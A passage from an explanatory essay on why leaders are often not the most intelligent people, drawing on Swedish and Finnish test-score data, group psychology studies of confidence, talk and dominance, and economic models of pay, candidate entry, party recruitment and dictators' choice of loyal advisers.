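Comparing occupations is more informative. The Swedish data that Adams and colleagues used include 148 heads of large companies and more than 9,000 doctors. The doctors had the higher average intelligence score. If intelligence counted equally in selection for both jobs, the company heads would have scored higher, because their job is far rarer. Applying the arithmetic of the worked example to both groups gives a correlation of about 0.44 between intelligence and becoming a doctor, and about 0.26 between intelligence and becoming the head of a large company. So intelligence seems to count for less in the selection of company heads. This may only be because medical schools admit people largely on grades and boards don't. The comparison provides little evidence about how much intelligence helps people once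 they have either job.

### Why comparing leaders with each other misleads

Selection distorts the comparison even more when we look only at people who already lead and ask whether the more intelligent ones stand out. FanSided's *More on the NBA Draft and why the tallest men can’t dribble* (2017) describes a simulation in which the traits of basketball prospects are unrelated in the population but appear negatively related among the top prospects. A short man with poor ball skills never becomes a prospect, so the short prospects are the skilled ones.

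The effect is very large in the worked example. Intelligence is unrelated to the rest of what makes people suitable in the whole population, but the two correlate at about −0.8 among the 1,000 leaders. An observer who knew only leaders would find that the cleverest tended to have less charm or drive, and might think that intelligence damages these qualities. Restriction of range, the shrinking of correlations inside selected groups, also lowers the correlation between intelligence and suitability, from 0.4 in the population to about 0.11 among the leaders.

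The NBA seems to provide a real case. According to Scientific American's *What Predicts NBA Success*, arm span and agility predicted how early teams picked a player, but they did not distinguish productive players from unproductive ones once earlier performance was taken into account. Restriction of range would weaken the relationship between physique and productivity even if scouts judged physique perfectly, though they may also overrate it. Restriction of range may also help explain why Adams and colleagues found that cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height account for little of the differences in pay among chief executives.

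### Does the explanation fit the Nordic scores?

If the correlation between intelligence and suitability is the same at every level, average IQ should rise steadily but slowly with rank. With a correlation of 0.4, the top 1% in suitability would average an IQ of 116, the top 0.1% would average 120, and the most suitable person in a million would, on average, have an IQ of 129.

Scores rise with rank among both Swedish politicians and Swedish chief executives. The pattern can be checked more exactly for the chief executives, because the number of men at each level is known. The table ranks them by company size, with larger companies counting as higher ranks, and shows how well a single correlation of 0.26 reproduces the average scores.

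| Swedish men running companies with assets of | Number | Predicted, in SDs above the population | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| any amount | about 26,000 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| more than 100 million kronor | 4,086 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| more than 1 billion kronor | 820 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| more than 10 billion kronor | 148 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The fit is very close for the three higher levels. The smallest companies lower the overall average, probably in part because so many of their chief executives are founders or heirs. Because the fit is good, these averages give no reason to think that anything works against intelligent people as they advance, though fitting three averages doesn't prove that the explanation is right.

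The spread of scores fits the explanation less well. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives were under-represented in every below-average score group and over-represented in every above-average one, as the explanation predicts. But it also predicts that about 23% of the large-company heads would receive the top score of 9, and only 17% did. The shortfall is about nine men out of 148, which could be chance.

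Earnings may be a bigger problem. Cowen reports that in another Swedish study, the link between intelligence and pay levelled off above about €60,000 a year, and the top 1% of earners scored lower than the people just below them. A constant correlation cannot produce that pattern. Cowen contrasts this with Finnish data, in which income doesn't decline among people with the highest IQs. The two results are compatible, because the Swedish one is about how intelligent high earners are and the Finnish one is about how much intelligent people earn. High pay is also not the same as power, and among chief executives the relationship between traits and pay was close to a straight line.

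If leaders are chosen for several traits at once, they should also stand out more on a combination of traits than on any single one. They do, but only slightly. The median large-company chief executive was ahead of 92% of men in non-cognitive ability alone and 95% on the weighted combination of all three measured traits. By the arithmetic used above, the combination correlates at only about 0.4 with whatever decides who gets these jobs, so more than four-fifths of the variation comes from something else. Samuli Knüpfer, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that the chief executives were not as smart as the team had expected. Their low cognitive scores are easy to explain if several traits count, but it is harder to say what the other traits are.

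The averages can show that selectors respond to things besides intelligence, but not whether those things make anyone a better leader, because the explanation defines suitability as whatever gets people chosen. Experience and good judgement would produce the same averages as family connections or luck. Height, for example, helped to predict who became a chief executive, though it is doubtful that tall people run companies better. The averages would be the same if boards just liked the look of tall candidates.

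## The view that contests for leadership reward confidence and talk

Many psychologists think that confidence and talkativeness help people become leaders in much the same way as height, which is easy to see but a poor guide to how well somebody will run a company. Groups want an able leader but cannot observe ability directly, so they judge by visible signs that are only loosely connected with it. Selectors may pass over the most intelligent candidate because they care more about other traits. If these psychologists are right, selectors may also do so by mistake, and would choose differently if they knew how able each candidate was.

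### Tested and perceived intelligence

Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled the results of 151 samples in *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004). Some samples had data on leader emergence (becoming a group's leader or being treated as one) and others on leader effectiveness (how well the group does because of its leader). The average correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21 after correcting for measurement error, and 0.27 after also correcting for restriction of range. Lord, De Vader and Alliger had estimated the correlation at about 0.5 in a much smaller review in 1986.

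A correlation of 0.27 means that intelligence predicts about 7% of the variation in leadership. Some personality traits predict it about as well. In *Personality and Leadership*, Judge, Bono and colleagues (2002) found correlations of 0.31 for extraversion, 0.28 for conscientiousness, 0.24 for both emotional stability and openness to experience, and 0.08 for agreeableness. So being outgoing predicts leadership slightly better than being intelligent does, though neither predicts it well. The correlation for intelligence is also very close to the 0.26 that reproduces the scores of Swedish chief executives. The match may be a coincidence, because leadership in these studies often means how the members of a small group rated each other.

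With a link this weak, groups will usually follow someone other than their most intelligent member. Suppose that groups of four, drawn at random from the population, always follow the person who ranks highest on some quality that correlates with intelligence at 0.2. The leaders will average about 3 IQ points above the population average. They will be the most intelligent member in about 32% of the groups, compared with 25% if the groups chose leaders at random.

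Judge, Colbert and Ilies also found that leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent other people thought someone was than with that person's scores on written tests. This could be because groups choose leaders who seem clever, or because people assume that whoever is leading must be clever. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure ability separately and watch what people do in the group.

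### Confident people who seem competent

Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, studied students who differed in dominance, meaning how assertive, forceful and self-assured they were. Paton (2009) describes the two experiments in *Survival of the loudest*. In the first, 68 undergraduates worked in groups of four to plan an imaginary non-profit organisation. They then watched videos of their sessions and rated each other's influence and competence, and independent judges rated them too. Both the judges and the other members thought the most outspoken students were more intelligent.

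The second experiment used a task with right answers to test whether dominant people really were more competent. Teams of four, 100 students in all, competed for $400 by solving mathematics problems from the business school admission test. The students gave their SAT mathematics scores to the researchers but not to their teammates. Teammates rated the more dominant students as better at mathematics, although their SAT scores were no higher. The most dominant quarter gave answers 63% of the time, and the least dominant quarter 36%. Anderson said in Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* that dominant people spoke up first and "nobody questioned what they said". On 94% of the problems, the team's final answer was the first one anybody proposed.

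According to Scientific American, the talkative students also gave more wrong answers than the quieter ones. They weren't necessarily less accurate, since someone who answers nearly twice as often with the same accuracy will give nearly twice as many right and wrong answers. Their teammates may have remembered the right answers and not kept count of the wrong ones.

The experiment is better evidence that groups overrate dominant people than that dominant people are no more able than others. If dominance and mathematical ability correlated at 0.2, a study of 100 people would have only about an even chance of detecting the correlation. College students are also a selected group, which makes any such correlation smaller. Paton quotes Anderson as saying that confidence and ability often go together, but that the relationship is often mild or absent.

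Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012), in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, studied confidence that a person's ability doesn't justify. In one of their six studies, 242 business students marked the items they recognised on a list of historical names, events and books. The researchers had invented some of the items, including "Queen Shaddock" and "Bonnie Prince Lorenzo". They counted students as more overconfident if they claimed to recognise more of the invented items. These students had higher status in their project teams at the end of the term.

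Another study in the same series examined how overconfident people come across. They talked more, sounded surer of themselves, offered more answers and seemed more relaxed, and observers took this behaviour as a sign of competence. Their teammates didn't generally see them as overconfident, so a group that wanted to avoid braggarts would have had trouble spotting them. Most of the overconfident students seem to have believed in their own ability, so they probably weren't lying, and a sincere mistake is hard for other people to detect.

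### Speaking time

People who talk more in a group are more likely to become its leader. This correlation is large and well established, but its cause is less clear. Some researchers hold that the quantity of talk, not its quality, decides who becomes a leader, which they call the babble hypothesis. But intelligent or outgoing people may talk more and become leaders for other reasons, or people may talk more because the group already treats them as the leader and keeps asking them what to do.

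MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues wrote in *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (2020) that earlier studies had failed to settle this. Some experimenters had controlled who talked, but only by limiting what participants could say to each other or what they knew. Others had let groups talk naturally but hadn't always taken account of the members' traits and roles. MacLaren and colleagues put 256 students into 33 groups of four to ten, and each group played a military or business simulation game on a computer. The students had ten minutes to plan and an hour to play, and they named the people they regarded as leaders.

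MacLaren and colleagues found that students who talked more received more nominations, even after adjusting for intelligence, personality, gender and the possibility that being treated as a leader makes people talk. So intelligence cannot be the main reason talkers become leaders. But an intelligence test score doesn't measure the quality of what someone says. A student who had played similar games before might talk a lot, give excellent advice and have an average score. The study also found that men received about one extra nomination on average just for being men.

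A replication had the same limitation. LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) describes how researchers divided 198 students into 38 teams, which met over Zoom to plan a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Each member had a role that came with information nobody else had, such as the weather forecast or a climber's health. The researchers assigned the roles at random so that outgoing people would not all end up in those that required more talking. They measured speaking time from recordings of the meetings and asked members to rank who had led the most. People who talked more again ranked higher.

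Unlike MacLaren and colleagues, the 2025 team found no significant difference between men and women who spoke for the same amount of time. This doesn't rule out a bias, and *Signaling with babble?*, the paper on the replication, raises the possibility that listeners interpret talk from men and women differently. The team also could not establish whether speaking steadily gives an advantage over speaking in bursts.

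These experiments make it quite likely that talking more helps people become leaders. They give much less support to the idea that content doesn't matter, because none of the participants filled the time with nonsense. Someone who talked at length without saying anything relevant would presumably get few votes.

### Dominance and prestige

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White gave a different account in 2001, arguing that people gain rank through dominance or prestige. Cheng et al. (2010) use the same distinction in their work on pride. People who rise by dominance intimidate others into giving way. People who rise by prestige have skills or knowledge, and others defer to them willingly, often because they hope to learn something. A gang leader mostly has dominance, while a respected surgeon mostly has prestige.

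"Dominance" has a harsher meaning here than in the work of Anderson and Kilduff. Their dominant students gained influence without frightening anybody, because teammates thought they were good at mathematics, so the teammates probably saw them as having prestige. The distinction matters because better information would undermine a leader who only seems competent, but it would not help a bully's victims, who already know they are being bullied.

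Intelligence should help people gain prestige, to the extent that it makes them good at things others value. There is no obvious reason it should help them much with intimidation. In a society that gives rank largely through dominance, leaders could easily be less intelligent than the people they control, even if everyone knew this.

Cheng et al. (2013) tested whether dominance and prestige both lead to influence. About 200 strangers solved a problem in small groups on camera and then rated each other, according to Medical Xpress (2012). Members who scored high on either dominance or prestige had more influence, as judged by their group, by outside observers and by a behavioural measure. The prestigious members were well liked but the dominant ones were not, so popularity doesn't explain why the groups followed dominant people. In a second study, eye tracking showed that people watching clips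 of the groups paid more attention to dominant and prestigious members than to the others.

*The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a September 2026 review, reports that researchers have found both routes in North America and in small-scale traditional societies around the world, though it also cites some dissenting work. In practice, the two routes often go together. *Academic achievement of peer group leaders and members*, a 2026 study of lasting groups of adolescents, found that leaders had better school results and more social competence than other members but were also more aggressive. School results are only a moderate guide to intelligence, but these leaders evidently had strengths other than being loud.

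### Whether confidence and talk deserve the reward

Confidence and sociability may be useful to a leader. Groups have to settle on a plan, and a person who proposes one and gets everyone to accept it has done part of the work, even if somebody else had a slightly better plan. The result of the mathematics experiment also seems less bad given that the dominant students were about as able as the others. A team that followed them did no worse than one that followed a member picked at random. It did worse only than a team that found its best mathematician and listened to that person.

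Talk also carries information. In the Everest simulation, a member who kept quiet about the weather forecast harmed the team. Michael Johnson, one of the researchers, told LSU that speaking time is associated with measures of intelligence but may better reflect traits such as dominance, and that nobody has properly worked out how reliable a signal it is. If it is a weak but real signal, a group with no other evidence is right to give it some weight, but it would be a mistake to keep relying on it when better evidence is available.

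These traits are probably more useful in some jobs than in others. Confidence should help a mayor who has to win over a hostile meeting more than it helps a team solving mathematics problems. But it may not make leaders better in general, since managers who put themselves forward can do worse than managers whom experimenters pick at random.

### Strangers and careers

Most of these experiments used students who had just met and who worked together for an hour or two. Candidates for real leadership jobs usually have careers that a board can examine. If groups follow confident talkers only because they lack better information, the effect should fade as people get to know each other.

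*The Rise and Fall of the Dominant Leader* (Darwinian Business, 2019) describes a study of student groups over a semester. Dominance initially raised people's status but stopped doing so within weeks, while prestige became more important. *Dominance benefits men and prestige benefits women in social influence* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which dominance and prestige initially worked differently for men and women, but the difference disappeared with time.

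Groups are also fairly good at finding able people when they can see results. *High Performers Emerge as Leaders in Small Groups* (Cunningham, 2019) describes an experiment at New York University in which groups of five saw a screen of dots for half a second and guessed how many there were. After each round, everybody's answers appeared on the screen. Over ten rounds, the people who guessed well emerged as leaders. The participants guessed in silence, so they had little chance to win others over with charm.

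The British Psychological Society describes a field study in Cornwall for which Charlotte Brand and Alex Mesoudi recruited 30 existing community groups, including choirs and chess clubs. Five members of each group took a 40-question general-knowledge quiz, first alone and then together. As in the laboratory, members with more influence over the group's answers got higher ratings for both prestige and dominance. But when each group had to nominate one person to answer bonus questions for everybody, neither rating predicted the choice. The groups tended to nominate whoever had scored highest alone, although nobody had told them the scores. They apparently knew who was good at quizzes and used that knowledge to choose someone for a specific job.

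*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how much participants could learn about the results of other people's choices. Prestige was a reliable guide to skill except in the condition with the poorest information, where several unskilled participants became prestigious. People who copy the prestigious then spread the error, because each new follower makes an unskilled person look more worth following.

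However, there are three reasons to doubt that time corrects most mistakes about leaders. One is that the first few minutes in a group can have lasting effects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Appearances Really Count When Rising to the Top* describes work by Gavin Kilduff and Adam Galinsky, who found that people who entered a new group feeling confident or happy gained higher status, and still had it when the group met again two days later. Somebody who speaks up early may get the interesting tasks, and so end up with a better record than an equally able person who didn't. Two days is very short compared with a career, though, so this finding is only suggestive.

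Overconfident people also don't reliably lose standing when their overconfidence is exposed. In three studies reported in *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013), group members learned how good their overconfident colleagues really were and still viewed them positively. The business students in the earlier study had likewise worked together for a whole term, which should have been long enough to notice who knew what.

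The best evidence comes from careers. Researchers measured students' personalities and looked at their jobs about 14 years later. The extraverted students had gained more power in their organisations, but the disagreeable ones had not. Their more aggressive behaviour helped them, but being less generous and cooperative hurt them about as much. So being outgoing seems to give people an advantage that lasts for years, which being unpleasant mostly doesn't.

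The Swedish conscription data point the same way. The non-cognitive score, on which chief executives stand out most, came from a single interview with a psychologist the conscript had never met, so it may partly measure a knack for impressing strangers. It predicted who would run a large company decades later, but the data can't show whether boards were misled by the same impressions as the psychologists or the psychologists were good at spotting traits that make people effective.

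## The view that candidates and selectors have reasons to pass over the ablest

Selectors who could measure every candidate's ability exactly might still end up with mediocre leaders, because the ablest people may not want the job or the selectors may be better off with someone less able. Economists have built formal models of both possibilities, and these models don't assume that anyone mistakes confidence for ability. If the models are right, better information about candidates would do little to improve the choice.

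Most of the models are about competence in office, which may differ from intelligence, and most of the tests measure competence by schooling or earnings.

### What able people give up

People who would be good at governing can often earn more outside politics, so they lose more by taking office. Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, express this as a simple rule. An able person earns *k* in private life, and a less able person earns 1, which is a smaller amount. Office is worth π to whoever holds it, counting pay, prestige and later career opportunities. Campaigning costs φ, and a candidate wins with probability *P*. An able person will stand only if

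*P* × (π − *k*) ≥ φ

A less able person who campaigns equally well faces the same condition with 1 in place of *k*, which is easier to meet. Suppose that the able person earns €150,000 and the less able person €100,000, that a campaign costs €5,000, and that each has an even chance of winning. If office is worth €140,000, the less able person stands, because the expected gain is €20,000 before campaign costs. The able person would be worse off in office, and will stand only if office is worth at least €160,000.

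Voters in this model prefer able candidates and can recognise them fairly well, so able people mostly win if office is rewarding enough for them to stand. Otherwise, voters have to choose from whoever is left. Caselli and Morelli stress that this would happen even if voters knew exactly how able every candidate was, because the able people wouldn't be on the ballot.

The rewards of office also depend on who already holds it. Few people want to join a profession that the public despises, or to sit on a council whose other members can't follow the budget. Two countries with identical populations could therefore end up with very different politicians, because able people are more likely to enter politics when other able people already have. Mediocre politicians may prefer to keep the rewards low, since better pay would bring in rivals who could beat them. Caselli and Morelli found that salaries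 in American state legislatures changed in only 41% of the state-years between 1980 and 1998. That fits their account, but legislators may instead have feared voters who resent pay rises.

There is good evidence that money affects whether politicians run. In 1990 the US Congress approved a 35% pay rise, which substantially increased the pensions of members who stayed until the end of 1992. Caselli and Morelli cite research showing that a significant number of members put off retirement to qualify. This doesn't show that money keeps out the ablest people. The closest thing to direct evidence in their review is a study of only one congressional seat, in New York, which fell vacant in 1984. Several well-qualified people considered running but decided against it, in some cases partly because of the pay and the cost of living in Washington, and left the race open to an extremist whom they would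 probably have beaten.

Even if high earners avoid politics, the effect on politicians' intelligence should be modest, because IQ and income correlate at only about 0.4 in the American data. A brilliant classicist on a modest salary, for example, gives up less income by entering politics than a dull but successful property developer. If politics attracted only people whose incomes were one standard deviation below average, their average IQ would still be about 94.

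Many people also go into politics because they care about policy. The economist Torsten Persson includes this motive in a model of Swedish local politics, where councillors keep their ordinary jobs but may lose some career progress. In Persson (2020), *Political Selection*, a set of lecture slides, a person enters politics if the personal satisfaction of serving is worth at least

δγ*y* − *m* × (*w* − (1 − δ)γ*y*)

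Here *y* is the person's present income, γ is how much it would grow in an ordinary career, and δ is the share of later income the person loses by doing political work. The chance of becoming mayor is *m*, and the mayor's salary is *w*.

Somebody who earns €50,000 now and expects €75,000 later would lose €7,500 if serving on the council cut those later earnings by a tenth. A 10% chance of a mayor's salary of €100,000 would offset €3,250 of that loss, so serving has to be worth at least another €4,250 to this person. For a colleague with the same present income who could expect €100,000 later, the figure is €9,000. People whose earnings will rise steeply therefore need more public spirit to serve than people whose earnings will stay flat. Somebody who dislikes meetings, publicity and compromise may not enter politics at any realistic salary, and intelligent people have no obvious reason to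 dislike these things less than others do.

### Leaving the job to somebody else

Plato argued that good people take office because they fear being ruled by someone worse. This motive is weak if whoever would otherwise rule is only slightly worse. Messner and Polborn (2003), in *Paying Politicians*, show that able people may then leave the job to the less able, even when everyone would prefer an able person to do it.

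Their model has a single post, such as the chair of a university department. Everyone knows how good each potential candidate would be, and the best person who stands always wins. The worst candidate wins only if nobody else stands, and in that case the job won't get done unless that person does it. An abler candidate can hope that somebody else will do it reasonably well.

In one of their examples, the job is worth nothing to the members of the group if nobody does it, 1 to each of them if the worst candidate does it, and up to 1.4 if a better candidate does. The post is unpaid, and the time and trouble of serving reduce a person's gain by between 0.5 and 0.99, except for a 2% chance that the loss is far larger. The worst candidate stands 98% of the time, because even a loss of 0.99 leaves them better off than if nobody did the job. Any other candidate can therefore expect at least 0.98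 by staying out, while even the best would get at most 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 by serving. So only the worst candidate ever stands, no matter how many better ones there are.

Higher pay can make able people even less likely to stand. Suppose one person would do a job worth 1.4 to everyone, at a personal cost of 1, and a less able person would do a job worth 1. If the post is unpaid, the less able person stands only 20% of the time. The abler person stands, because serving yields 0.4 and staying out yields an expected 0.2. Now suppose a salary of 0.3 raises the less able person's chance of standing to 80%. The abler person would get 0.7 by serving but can expect 0.8 by staying out, and so stays out. Only a salary above 0.6 ensures that the abler person stands even if the less able one is certain to. Messner and Polborn agree that high enough pay attracts able candidates, but they show that a small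 increase may deter them.

The result depends on how the group fills the post. Messner and Polborn contrast their model with one by Bilodeau and Slivinski, in which everyone waits for someone to volunteer and the first volunteer gets the job. In that model the ablest person volunteers immediately, because everyone knows that the others would eventually stop finding it worthwhile to volunteer. A search committee might also get the ablest person to serve by asking them last, when nobody else is left to do the job.

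These arguments fit small groups and unattractive posts best. In a department of twenty, members notice the difference between a good chair and a bad one, and they know each other well enough to guess who will stand. Someone considering a run for a national parliament can't expect to change its average quality, so they have little reason to work out who else might run. National office also usually brings enough prestige that candidates want to win. Messner and Polborn suggest that their model may also apply to New Hampshire's state legislators, who earned $200 for a two-year term.

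### Whether pay attracts abler candidates

Italian law sets mayors' pay by population, and the salary rises by 33% when a municipality reaches 5,000 inhabitants. Towns just above that threshold should otherwise be very similar to towns just below it, so a sudden difference between their mayors is probably an effect of pay. Gagliarducci and Nannicini made this comparison for 1993 to 2001 in *Do Better Paid Politicians Perform Better?* (2011). They chose the 5,000 threshold because at most other pay thresholds the law also changed something else, such as the size of the council.

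Higher pay attracted candidates with 0.9 more years of schooling than the average of about 14 years in slightly smaller towns. The winning mayors had 0.88 more years. More of the candidates came from white-collar jobs such as law and management. These results support Caselli and Morelli and show no sign of the opposite effect that Messner and Polborn thought possible.

The 33% pay rise probably had only a small effect on intelligence, though. If years of schooling have an SD of about three and correlate with test scores at about 0.5, as they do in Sweden, 0.88 more years would correspond to about 2 more IQ points.

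Better-paid mayors also collected the town's revenue about 7% faster. Gagliarducci and Nannicini concluded that higher pay improved performance mostly by attracting more competent people, rather than by making mayors keener on re-election. They compared the same mayors in their first and second terms. Mayors can't serve more than two terms in a row, so the prospect of keeping the salary can't motivate them in the second.

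Other evidence mostly supports a link between politicians' pay and their ability. Gagliarducci and Nannicini describe a study by Ferraz and Finan of Brazilian municipalities, where the constitution caps councillors' pay according to population. Higher pay attracted more candidates and better-educated ones. In Sweden, Persson reports that municipalities with higher mayoral salaries had abler candidates at the top of their party lists, and that people who entered politics from occupations with steeper earnings growth were less able. His model implies these correlations, but they don't establish causation, since richer municipalities might have both better-paid mayors and abler residents. Pay may matter less when voters don't choose the mayor directly. Under Italian rules without direct election, higher salaries have gone with better-educated councillors but not with better-educated mayors.

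### Parties that leave out their best recruit

A party can also have reasons to turn away an able recruit. Parties depend on members who raise money, organise supporters and knock on doors, usually for little or no pay. The main reward a party can offer them is a nomination. *Mediocracy* (Mattozzi and Merlo, 2011) models recruits as competing for the nomination by working for the party. In the model, an outstanding recruit discourages the others, who see little chance of winning.

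If θ₁ is the ability of the best recruit and θ₂ that of the second best, the total effort the party can expect is

(1 + θ₂/θ₁) × θ₂/2

Suppose the three ablest people available have abilities of 10, 5 and 4.8. If the party recruits the top two, it can expect an effort of (1 + 0.5) × 2.5 = 3.75. If it leaves out the ablest and recruits the other two, it can expect (1 + 0.96) × 2.4 ≈ 4.70, which is about 25% more.

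A party that picks a weaker candidate is more likely to lose the election. Parties will accept this risk when they care more about members' work than about winning, or when the voting system makes a candidate's quality less decisive. Mattozzi and Merlo compare winner-takes-all elections with proportional ones, in which a somewhat weaker candidate is at less of a disadvantage. In the published paper, Mattozzi and Merlo (2015) claim only that, when political talent is scarce, parties are more likely to recruit mediocre candidates under proportional voting.

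The "mediocre" recruits in the model's example are the second and third best people available, and Mattozzi and Merlo show that a party never chooses the worst. A party gains from excluding the best person only if that person is far ahead of the rest. Such gaps will be rare in a country with thousands of potential politicians, although they may be common in a small local branch. The model can therefore explain why a party excludes one brilliant person, but not why its politicians in general are less intelligent than doctors.

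### Leaders who fear able followers

The interests of a party's leader can also differ from those of the party. Able colleagues help the party win, but one of them might replace the leader. Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man*, modelled a leader who chooses the party's candidates and then faces a leadership contest among those who get elected. The leader has competence *l*, the share of competent followers is *r*, and ε is a random change in the leader's popularity, with positive values meaning bad luck. The leader survives if

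*r* − *l* + ε < 0

With *l* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.7, the leader survives unless popularity falls by 0.1 or more. A leader with *l* = 0.4 and the same followers survives only if popularity happens to rise by more than 0.3. To be as safe as the first leader, the weaker one would have to reduce the share of competent followers to 0.3. Weak leaders should therefore choose weaker followers, even though the party loses votes as a result.

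Swedish local parties are a suitable place to check whether leaders pass over able candidates. Leaders have a lot of influence over the candidate lists, and councillors have typically been active in the party for about seven years before their election, so leaders know whom they are choosing. Besley and colleagues studied seven parties in 290 municipalities over ten elections, from 1982 to 2014, and found that more competent leaders had more competent followers. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because an able leader may attract able people, and some towns have more of them.

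A change of party rules provided a better test. In 1993 the Social Democrats required their local branches to alternate men and women on their lists. Inger Segelström, who later chaired the party's women's organisation, recalled that the quota became known informally as "the crisis of the mediocre man", though many people had expected it to lower the quality of candidates. Besley and colleagues compared branches with few women, where the rule made a large difference, with branches that already had equal numbers, where it made very little.

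The competence of male politicians rose significantly, especially where the quota had brought in the most women, while the women's competence stayed about the same. Male local leaders also became more competent as a group. Mediocre ones left, and their more competent successors seem to have chosen better candidates.

Simple arithmetic could explain part of the result. A party with fewer places for men can drop the weakest ones, which raises the average of those who remain whether or not the leader feared competition. This doesn't explain as easily why mediocre leaders seem to have left before their followers improved. But the model doesn't clearly predict what happened either. Besley and colleagues point out that a mediocre leader might react to a quota by choosing mediocre women and even fewer competent men. They had to add the possibility of resignation to make the model fit the evidence.

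The study also measures competence by the earnings score, which is only a weak guide to intelligence, although Besley and colleagues describe the two as strongly related. The quota may have replaced men who were poor at their jobs with men who were good at them, without changing the men's average intelligence much.

*Gender quotas and the crisis of the mediocre man*, a blog post by Besley about the research, suggests that company leaders may also be comfortable among "non-threatening mediocrity". This is plausible, and firms have a separate reason to pass over some able people, since promoting the best engineer means losing their engineering work. But the Swedish evidence is about political parties, and a chief executive usually answers to a board rather than to a vote of subordinates.

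### Rulers who need loyalty

A party leader who loses an internal vote goes back to an ordinary job, but a deposed dictator may be imprisoned or killed. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed how a dictator chooses advisers in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their model, an adviser who is good at judging how dangerous a plot is will also be good at judging when to join one. An able adviser therefore protects the ruler better against others but is also more likely to betray him.

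Suppose that a dull adviser stops half of all plots and never betrays the ruler, while an able one stops 90% of plots but betrays the ruler with probability 0.2. If a plot comes with probability 0.4, the ruler's chances of survival are

Dull adviser: 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

Able adviser: (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

So a ruler who wants to survive chooses the dull adviser, even though the able one is much better at the job. Competence matters more when plots are more common, and above a plot probability of about 0.48 the able adviser is the safer choice.

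A plot against a weak ruler is more likely to succeed, so it is more tempting to join. The example leaves this out by keeping the risk of betrayal fixed, which is why it seems to imply that the most threatened rulers hire the ablest advisers. If plots come with probability 0.6 and the able adviser still betrays with probability 0.2, the ruler survives with probability 0.75, compared with 0.70 under the dull adviser. If the risk of betrayal rises to 0.3, the ruler's probability of survival with the able adviser falls to 0.66. Egorov and Sonin expected weak and vulnerable rulers to be especially likely to sacrifice competence.

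The choice also depends on what happens to the ruler after losing power. Suppose the able adviser runs the economy better, so that staying in power is worth 1.1 to the ruler instead of 1. With the original figures, a ruler who could retire safely would choose the able adviser, because 0.77 × 1.1 ≈ 0.84 is more than 0.80. But if losing power meant prison or death, and the ruler counted that as a loss of more than about 1.4 on the same scale, the dull adviser would be better, because the slightly higher chance of staying in power would outweigh the economic gain.

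In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes this worse over time. A ruler who represses opponents faces fewer threats but has more to fear from losing power, and so puts more weight on loyalty. Eventually nobody near the ruler can prevent a terrible decision. They give Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation as examples.

Able advisers may be less loyal even if they are no better at plotting, because they have better prospects if the regime falls. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models subordinates who choose how loyal to be based on their other options. A good economist could be useful to the next government, while a mediocre old friend of the dictator would probably lose everything, so the friend has more reason to defend the regime.

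These models are difficult to test because rulers don't publish their assessments of their advisers. The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a column by one of the two economists who wrote the 2011 paper, describes the paper's model as a "toy model" better suited to illustration than to precise forecasts. That applies even more to the figures above.

The best-known evidence comes from China. In *Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) studied the careers of provincial leaders, from whom the Communist Party chooses many of its top politicians. Good economic performance in a province improved its leader's chance of promotion more if the leader was connected to top politicians. They suggest that connections make junior officials more loyal, so top politicians can safely promote the competent ones. Likewise, in the example, when plots come with probability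 0.4, the able adviser becomes the better choice once the risk of betrayal falls below about 0.17.

So the trade-off doesn't always produce incompetent officials. A ruler who can find people who are both able and trustworthy will prefer them, though competent officials without the right connections still lose out. The Chinese result has other possible explanations. For example, top politicians may know their former colleagues better and so be able to tell skill from luck. Economic growth is also a poor measure of an official's intelligence, because it depends on many other things.

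### The models and the Nordic scores

Politicians in Sweden and Finland score above the population average on intelligence tests, the opposite of what we would expect if lost income kept able people out of politics everywhere. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that Swedish politicians also earned substantially more than other people before they took office, so on average they had more income to lose. Jokela and colleagues note that many of the theories cast doubt on whether such positive selection is possible.

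But these countries make it unusually easy for able people to enter politics. Swedish councillors keep their ordinary jobs, so they give up little of *k*. Candidates spend almost nothing on campaigns, because parties pay for most campaigning, and even the few who campaign for personal votes typically spend less than $600. Mayors do work full time, but they usually earn enough to be in the country's top 5%. Caselli and Morelli expected politicians to be among a country's best people where office is rewarding. The Nordic scores therefore don't refute their model, only the idea that democracies always repel talent. Public spirit must matter too, because Persson found that ability was also high in parties with little chance of winning the mayor's post.

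Positive selection can also occur when many intelligent people are reluctant to lead. In the hypothetical society described earlier, the 1,000 leaders have an average IQ of 120 if suitability correlates with intelligence at 0.4. If half of all people with an IQ above 145 refused to lead, and the next most suitable people took their places, the average would fall by only about half a point, because so few of the leaders came from that group. Even if half of everyone with an IQ above 115 refused, the leaders would average about 116. Average scores can therefore show that reluctance isn't strong enough to reverse positive selection, but not that it is absent. Reluctance might partly explain why Swedish politicians score lower than doctors.

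Politicians in Sweden and Finland are abler on average than the people they represent, even though both countries use proportional voting, which Mattozzi and Merlo thought made mediocre recruitment more likely. In Sweden, candidates at the top of the lists also score higher than those further down, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for mediocrity. But a few hundred local branches could each be turning away one exceptionally able candidate without much effect on these averages. The quota study shows more directly that selectors in such a country can still have a motive for choosing weaker candidates. Leaders who fear competition seem to make some local parties worse than others without making politicians as a whole less able than the population.

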